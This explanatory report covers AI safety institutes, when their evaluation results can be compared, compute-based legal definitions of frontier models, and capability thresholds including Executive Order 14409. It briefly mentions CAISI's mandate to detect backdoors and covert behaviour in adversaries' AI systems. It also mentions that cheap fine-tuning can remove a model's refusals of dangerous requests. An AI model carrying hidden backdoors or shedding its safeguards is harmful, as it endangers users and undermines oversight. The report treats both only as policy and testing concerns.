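# Shared definitions of "frontier" and "secure" AI and the comparability of national evaluations

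## What do the national AI institutes test, and when are two of their results comparable?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, mainly to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now work together in a network of such bodies. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so several institutes often have reason to test the same one. Officials would like to compare results across countries, but often they cannot. One common explanation is that governments have never agreed on definitions of "frontier", which identifies the models that should be tested, and "secure", which describes the state a tested system should be in.

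### The institutes and their network

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adopts a definition of these institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". The definition does not specify legal powers, so institutes with very different powers fit it.

The British and American institutes have both changed names. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence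 (CAISSI), as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its best-known work still carries the name CAISI.

These two institutes mostly test for dangerous capabilities. The British institute describes its evaluations as measurements of capabilities that may pose risks. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also told CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Testing for backdoors is a rather different job, because it concerns what somebody else could do to the user instead of what the user could do with the model.

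Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. The British institute relies on the goodwill of largely American companies and, as became clear in the autumn of 2026, of the American government. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). It dropped the request within about two weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

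The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than the UK and US institutes. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). A bad result from the EU can therefore lead to a company losing access to the EU market, while a bad result from the UK or US institute is only advisory, though a company may have strong reasons to act on it.

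The institutes also differ in funding and openness. The Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August 2026. Outsiders cannot compare a published result with an unpublished one, even if both governments define their terms well.

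The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is meant to bring the institutes together. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The idea dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the early steps. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement in Seoul but take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined later. China is not a member. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

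The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still listed the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then they had run joint tests and finished a first guidance document.

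The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is loosely organised and is not a regulator. Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it does not set standards and had no formal procedure for making decisions. They saw it as a gathering of separate bodies. If its members agree on a definition, each government still has to decide whether to use it.

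### What an evaluation is

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks that testers present to a model. In the simplest kind, testers give the model a few hundred multiple-choice questions, each in a fixed format, and report the share it answers correctly. When a question has many acceptable answers, a human expert or, increasingly, another language model marks the response against a written grading scheme.

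The meaning of "evaluation" is not fully settled. The Network acknowledges that others call a single set of tasks a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. In August 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification, while testing continued.

The distinction between a model and a system matters more in practice. The model is the trained network. The system is the product around it: the standing instructions, tools, searchable documents, input and output filters, and interface. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model's tendency to make things up. A general-purpose model might fabricate a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same tendency might fabricate a refund policy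 or, if it can take actions, process the wrong refund.

Most evaluation research has focused on models, though the public only uses systems. By February 2026, members of the Network had agreed that systems should be evaluated but had not settled how, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Xia and Zhu (2024) had already argued in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* that AI researchers, software engineers and governance people use different terms and practices, which makes it harder to evaluate anything as complicated as a whole system.

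### Four things that have to match

Two results are comparable when a gap between them larger than chance would produce can only come from a difference between the things tested. This requires both evaluators to have matched the object they tested, the property they set out to measure, the procedure and, if they want to compare verdicts as well as scores, the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Suppose two institutes, Northern and Southern, both publish results on a model called Heron.

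The first thing to check is which version of the model each institute tested. Northern gets Heron from the developer before release, with its safeguards (technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help) switched off. Southern tests the public version a month later, with all safeguards on. On the same hundred questions about toxins, Heron answers 70 correctly for Northern and 10 for Southern. Both results are correct and they don't conflict, because Northern measured the model's knowledge of toxins and Southern measured how much of it a member of the public can get.

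A mismatch is harder to spot when both institutes use the same version with the same safeguards but reach it through different hosting companies. One host may compress the model to save memory, or reduce the length of text it can take in, and the Network warns that the same underlying model can then show materially different capabilities. The model's name alone is therefore too little information to support a comparison, and the Network advises recording the model version, the provider, all the settings and whether the safeguards were on.

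The next factor is the measurement construct, the ability or property that testers mean to measure. Both institutes publish a report on Heron's "cyber capability". Northern gave Heron source code and counted how many planted flaws it found, which was 80%. Southern asked it to carry an attack through a simulated company network from start to finish, and it succeeded 15% of the time. One newspaper writes that Heron is a skilled hacker and another that it is a poor one. Vocabulary does cause the problem here, because the shared term makes two unrelated numbers look like rival answers to one question. The Network recommends writing a precise, operational definition of the construct before testing starts and measuring its parts separately. Agreeing on a definition of "frontier" would not have helped, because the term that needed defining was "cyber capability".

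Procedure covers everything from the wording of the prompts to the scoring, and small choices in it can affect scores more than the differences people care about. Suppose Heron has a 20% chance of solving any task in a set on each independent try. Northern allows one try per task and can expect a score of about 20%. Southern allows ten tries and counts the task as solved if any succeeds. The chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so Southern can expect about 89%, even though the model, the tasks and the stated construct are the same. Either choice is defensible, because a single try better reflects ordinary use, while ten tries better reflect what a patient attacker could get.

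Chance can also make the two scores differ. If Northern and Southern each draw their own hundred questions from the same large pool and Heron's true success rate is 60%, the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap between them is about 7 points. The institutes could then report scores up to 14 points apart for no other reason, which is partly why the Network wants every result to come with a statement of its uncertainty.

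Institutes can sometimes run comparable tests without following identical procedures. The Network distinguishes scoring, which should always follow the same criteria, from the way testers get answers out of the model, which can vary with the purpose of the test. An institute that wants to know how models respond to one particular prompt should use that prompt for every model. If it wants to know the best each model can do, a fixed prompt is unfair, because wording that suits one model may hold back another. Testers then adjust the prompts, tools and settings for each model, which they call capability elicitation. For those results to be comparable, testers need to match something like the quality of their effort, which is much harder to specify than a prompt. An institute with more staff and computing time can search longer for settings that work, so its larger budget may lead to higher scores.

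Lastly, two evaluators can reach different verdicts from the same result. Suppose Northern and Southern test Heron in exactly the same way, and both find that it completes 40% of a set of computer intrusion tasks. Northern passes any model that completes fewer than half. Southern fails any model that completes even one of five tasks it considers intolerable, and Heron has completed one. Northern therefore announces a pass and Southern a failure. Real evaluators have no universal standard for deciding what counts as a pass. For deployed systems, Singapore AISI suggests identifying the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and otherwise comparing a system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same work or with similar systems.

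The Network left the interpretation of results out of its guidance, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. Adan and colleagues held that the acceptable level of risk is more a matter of values than of evidence, and that the Network should stay out of it. CSIS similarly imagined a common scale on which each country marks its own limit according to its tolerance for risk, as happens with car and aircraft safety. On this view, Northern and Southern have no problem as long as both publish the 40%. A problem arises when an institute publishes only the word "pass", because readers then cannot recover the score and have to guess the rule.

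### Where "frontier" and "secure" come in

The claim that governments need shared definitions appears in the same CSIS report. It attributes the limits on evaluation to a "lack of consensus on key definitions", such as those of a "frontier" model and a "secure" system, and to a lack of consensus on the steps involved in testing, evaluation and monitoring. Agreeing on the definitions would not necessarily bring agreement on those steps.

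A definition of "frontier" mostly determines which models get tested. The Network explains the word as meaning cutting-edge capabilities, while *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* uses it for highly capable models that could prove sufficiently dangerous. Suppose Heron is a small, cheap model that is capable but well behind the leaders on almost everything, yet unusually good at toxicology. An institute using the first definition could reasonably ignore Heron, but one using the second probably should test it. There would then likely be only one result, with nothing to compare it to. If both institutes test Heron anyway, they can get comparable scores even if they disagree about whether it is a frontier model.

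The definition of "secure" affects the test more than the definition of "frontier" does, because it bears on what testers measure and what counts as passing. If Northern calls a system secure when outsiders cannot steal the model, and Southern when users cannot get it to help with a weapon, their certificates cover different properties. Even a perfect definition of "secure" would not by itself specify the version of the model or the number of tries, so the results of 20 and 89 would not change.

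Does comparability require agreement on which models count, what to measure, how to measure it, or what score is good enough? People who want definitions first assume that institutes cannot align their procedures until they agree on terms. Institutes could instead start by testing the same model side by side, and learn in the process what each of them meant by those terms.

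## Which laws define a frontier model by training compute, and how well does that work?

Most laws that single out frontier models define them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The developer of a model that falls between the two thresholds therefore has extra duties in the EU but none under the state laws. The US federal government has its own category, in Executive Order 14409, which depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

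### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It learns from text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how to adjust the parameters so that the prediction would have been better, which takes about four more operations per parameter. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

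training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. A model trained on the same number of tokens would reach the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the Californian threshold at about 1.1 trillion.

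The formula is approximate. For instance, it omits the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. This hardly matters for the model above, because the estimate would have to be off by a factor of nearly three to cross either threshold. But for a model estimated at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a small error could change whether the law applies.

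The formula also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A dense model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much.

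The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models gives developers two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model's architecture, as above, and one from the hardware. For the hardware estimate, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor with access to a company's records can check one estimate against the other. An outsider usually can't, since companies with closed models often publish neither the size of the model nor the number of chips.

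### The American line and its origin

The number 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. No model on the market exceeded it at the time, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the definition changed. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already adopted the number. The Illinois threshold still mirrors the order's, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

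According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier law, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and from 2027 a new state body would have set the compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that it kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the cost test and the separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

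New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through the same simplification. The bill introduced in the New York State Assembly also had the $100 million test, which required developers to price their compute at average US cloud rates at the start of training. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a larger model, or its output, is used to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Governor Hochul signed a version with both features in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed both. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition as nearly a verbatim copy of California's, and the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) supports this description.

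Dropping the cost test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. At 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, so the two thresholds coincide. Once a dollar buys more than that, a developer can pass 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and the old New York law would not have covered that model. Under the new law, cheaper computing can only increase the number of models covered.

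The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Although no treaty or standards body has settled the definition, the three state laws define a frontier model almost identically, mostly because the later legislatures copied the first.

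Two federal proposals use the same compute threshold. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its main difference in coverage is that it applies a revenue threshold to every "frontier developer", while the state laws apply one only to "large" frontier developers. Representatives of both parties introduced the second proposal, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by spending on AI as well as by revenue. It would also stop states from imposing similar duties, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

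South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases safety duties on training compute, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

| Law or bill | Status | Compute line | What else affects coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51 | In force | More than 10²⁵ | The developer can rebut the presumption; the Commission can designate models below the line and can amend the line by delegated act |
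| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ and over $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model | Covered developers that had spent over $5 million on one such model and over $100 million in total |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
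| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties, with a yearly outside audit, above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue threshold for all frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, "large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending; "very large" means above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

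California's SB 53 mainly requires companies that cross its compute threshold to publish information. Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require companies to give models to CAISI or any other safety institute. It does make voluntary sharing easier, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment and so doesn't trigger the duty to publish.

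### How the European definition differs

The AI Act uses the category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". Training compute is only one way for a model to qualify. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

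A developer can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the test as showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation describes it as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. The two tests would usually give the same result, but they could differ for a model like Heron, which is weak at almost everything except toxicology, if its developer had trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations.

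The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking again, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the models in the category.

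California has no equivalent of either route. A developer that uses 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model can't get out by showing that the model is mediocre, and state officials can't add a worrying model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. This makes the Californian rule easier to apply, but it will misclassify some models, and nobody has the power to correct those errors case by case.

The threshold itself is easier to change in Europe too. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that does not need the full legislative procedure, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware among the reasons for doing so. The Commission has not done so yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page marks the changes in a text consolidated to 27 July. But the threshold was still 10²⁵ in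 October, when *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) described the European rules.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it, with a review at least every two years.

### What counts towards the total

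After the first long training run on a huge body of text, developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. New York and Illinois use the same wording, and the FRONTIER Act's wording is nearly the same.

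As Cooley notes, later training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the first run did not. A model first trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model after slightly more than 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The company may well keep selling it under the same name. To determine the model's legal category, an institute then needs to know which version it has, just as it does when comparing test scores.

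One minor difference is that the American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, while Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a model trained partly with integer arithmetic would therefore have a lower total under Article 51.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, can make a much bigger difference. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate it in the training total. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, so it's unclear whether that computation counts as part of the "original training run".

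Training a small model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. If a larger model with a trillion parameters wrote all of those tokens, writing them would take another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This assumes about two operations per parameter per token, because generating text doesn't involve adjusting the model's parameters. The total counted under the EU rules would then be 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold. This is an extreme case. If the larger model wrote only 100 billion of the tokens, that would add 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the small model would stay under the threshold.

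Companies often modify models that other developers have released. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on the original developer's duties, only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects this when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

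If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²² for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. A company that modified the 400-billion-parameter model without knowing its training compute would face a limit 3.6 times lower than a company that knew.

The one-third rule makes sense for modifications meant to make a model much stronger, but it works less well for changes to safeguards. Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and it can change what a malicious user gets from the model more than a great deal of ordinary training would. The Commission could still treat that as a significant change, since a third is only the point at which it expects one, but a tester couldn't identify the change from the amount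 of compute used.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all, and its history shows how much these figures depend on judgement. The working paper that the Commission put out for consultation earlier in 2025 suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP for models that generate text, images or video. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

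### Does the line pick out the right models?

SB 53's instructions for California's yearly review probably contain the best official case for defining frontier models by compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two. A company has to reserve its chips before a training run, so it knows roughly how large the run will be. SB 53 can therefore treat a developer as a frontier developer once it has begun a run that it intends to take past the compute threshold. A capability test couldn't be used at that point because there is no model to test yet. Checking the total also takes little work, whereas a thorough evaluation needs experts, computing time and access to the model.

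A compute threshold works less well when it has to be verified. Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", which is fair if an auditor can see the records. Outsiders without access to those records have to rely on estimates, which are weakest for the companies that disclose least.

The Center for Data Innovation's first complaint is that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis. That seems right, but it isn't enough to reject the threshold, since many useful legal limits are round numbers that could have been somewhat higher or lower. How well the threshold works depends on how often it leaves out dangerous models or catches harmless ones, and on whether either mistake will become more common.

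As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses dangerous models more often. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and in the third year it would take fewer operations than even the European threshold. The third-year model would still have any ability the original had to help someone build a weapon.

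If "frontier" means the most capable models at a given time, an older level of ability will no longer be at the frontier after three years, because the leaders will have moved on. That resolves the difficulty only if the law is meant to cover just the leaders. California's legislators seem to have recognized this limitation, since they included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

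The FRONTIER Act would require the official in charge to set the compute threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would, oddly, allow the official only to raise it.

Distillation is a quicker way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and keep much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The think tank lists other methods with a similar effect, such as pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little. New York's first version of the RAISE Act dealt with distillation directly, but the state dropped that provision when it aligned its law with California's, leaving a known gap in the definition.

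The EU guidelines offer a partial remedy. Technology's Legal Edge interprets them as keeping smaller variants of a large model in the general-purpose category if the large model qualified. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data also helps a little, but it adds little to the total when a company distils a model with a modest amount of text. If a small model still turns out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to find out about it and then use its power to designate it.

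Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer queries. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and much of the compute they use goes to doing this for each query. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that companies train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning, which does count, so the total reflects some of the extra ability. But the total can't reflect how long a user later lets the model work or how many attempts it gets. Heron scored far higher with ten tries than with one, on the same training compute.

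A definition based on capability would have the same problem unless it fixed in advance how long a model can spend answering. The objection is therefore a better argument against using training compute to measure danger than against using it to choose which models to examine.

The newest counts bear on the complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation quotes figures from the research group Epoch AI that put Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that still only a handful of models had crossed that line by July 2026. Both sources give a projection of roughly 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Rijo reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers above the European threshold as of June 2025, a little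 over two years after GPT-4 became the first to cross it. That count is now almost a year and a half old, and the true number is almost certainly higher.

The think tank calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But the burden is lighter than it appears from the raw numbers, because the 33 models came from only 12 developers and the state laws impose the expensive duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. A smaller company in California mostly has to publish the short report, which it can include in the model card that many developers already write for a new model. In Europe, it could also try to rebut the presumption.

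Revenue is a crude basis for lightening a company's regulatory burden, since a new company can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act also considers AI spending, but a company must still meet the revenue condition to count as "large". A company that had spent $5 billion on AI and had $40 million in revenue over the three years would therefore fall outside that tier.

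Having more models above the threshold is more of a problem for the institutes. CAISI, on its small budget, could not examine 200 models in any depth, so a threshold that 200 models meet does little to help it choose which ones to examine.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on what "frontier" is supposed to mean. If it means the few models that lead the field, 200 is far too many, and the threshold should rise as the leading models use more compute. If it means models that could help cause a catastrophe, there may be 200 of them by 2030, and raising the threshold would exempt some of them because others had become stronger. The laws differ on this even where they set the same threshold. California's reviewers have to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", while the official under the FRONTIER Act would have to keep it tied to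 catastrophic risk.

Neither version would cover a highly specialised model. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The law would not cover a model trained only on the chemistry of toxins, however much compute was used to train it.

Compute is still hard to beat as a first filter, but it is not a good measure of whether a model is dangerous. The European law handles this better because it allows evidence about capabilities to be used to cover a model below the compute threshold or exempt one above it. The Center for Data Innovation goes further and wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on capabilities, with a process for updating it. CAISI would still need an easy way to choose which models to test against that definition, and compute would be an obvious choice.

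## How does a definition by capability work, and who decides that a model meets it?

A definition by capability categorizes a model by what tests show it can do, rather than by how much computation its training took. The definition can be relative or absolute. A relative definition covers models about as capable as the best current ones. An absolute definition covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, no matter how many other models can do it too. AI companies have included absolute thresholds in their safety policies since 2023. The US federal government has had its own capability-based category since June 2026, and the test for inclusion is classified.

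### Relative and absolute definitions

The best-known relative definition comes from the voluntary safety commitments that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, defines "frontier AI" as versatile general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The EU also defines "high impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models.

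*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier* (2026), by the think tank Center for American Progress, uses the Seoul wording and calls it "a moving relative benchmark" because a model drops out of the category as better ones appear.

Taken literally, the Seoul definition is also very narrow, because a model must match the best models on everything. A model that leads in programming but trails in biology wouldn't qualify, and at times no model might. People read the definition more loosely, as something like "in the leading group". The same think tank gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead but still counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models. This looser reading doesn't specify how far behind a company can fall before it no longer counts. The definition also leaves open whether "the most advanced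 models" include those that companies have built but not released. If they do, a new public model could already be behind the frontier when it is released.

Companies write most absolute definitions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic background. Whether a model meets this threshold does not depend on how it compares with other models, so if every model on the market could give that much help in 2028, all of them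 would meet it.

To set such a threshold, a company starts with a threat model, an account of how somebody could cause a catastrophe with the model's help. It works out which ability the model would need to give that help and sets the threshold at that ability. It then tests its models and strengthens its protections if one reaches the threshold. OpenAI, for example, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

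The companies word similar thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Microsoft has four levels, and its "High" includes meaningful help for someone with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. A model that gave a chemistry graduate that kind of help would probably meet the threshold at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. But a model that gave some help only to people with PhDs would reach "Medium" at Microsoft and no threshold at the other two.

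The baseline a model is compared with can matter more than the level of capability a definition requires. OpenAI compares what novices can do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Suppose a free model already helps novices make a certain toxin, and a company then finishes a second model that helps them equally well. The second model crosses the threshold if the baseline is the tools of 2021. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that it doesn't, because the free model had already made the toxin accessible. So even under an absolute definition, whether a model qualifies can depend on what other models can do.

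Governments have so far left companies to write most of these definitions. In Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, but companies set the thresholds in METR's comparison themselves. California's SB 53 uses compute to identify the models it covers and requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes slightly further, requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under either text, two companies could comply and still disagree about whether the same model meets a threshold.

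### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order created the category "covered frontier model", which depends only on what a model can do in cybersecurity. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the process for deciding whether a model falls into this category.

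As a first step, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and determine the score at which a model becomes covered. NIST, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role. CAISI, the American member of the Network, therefore does not decide which models the US government regards as frontier models.

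The director of the NSA makes the decision after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order is a little ambiguous about what the director decides. The sentence granting the power follows one about setting the threshold, so a strict reader might conclude that the director only sets the threshold. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models, Advances Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reads the power as covering the designation of individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both, and objects that one official then writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

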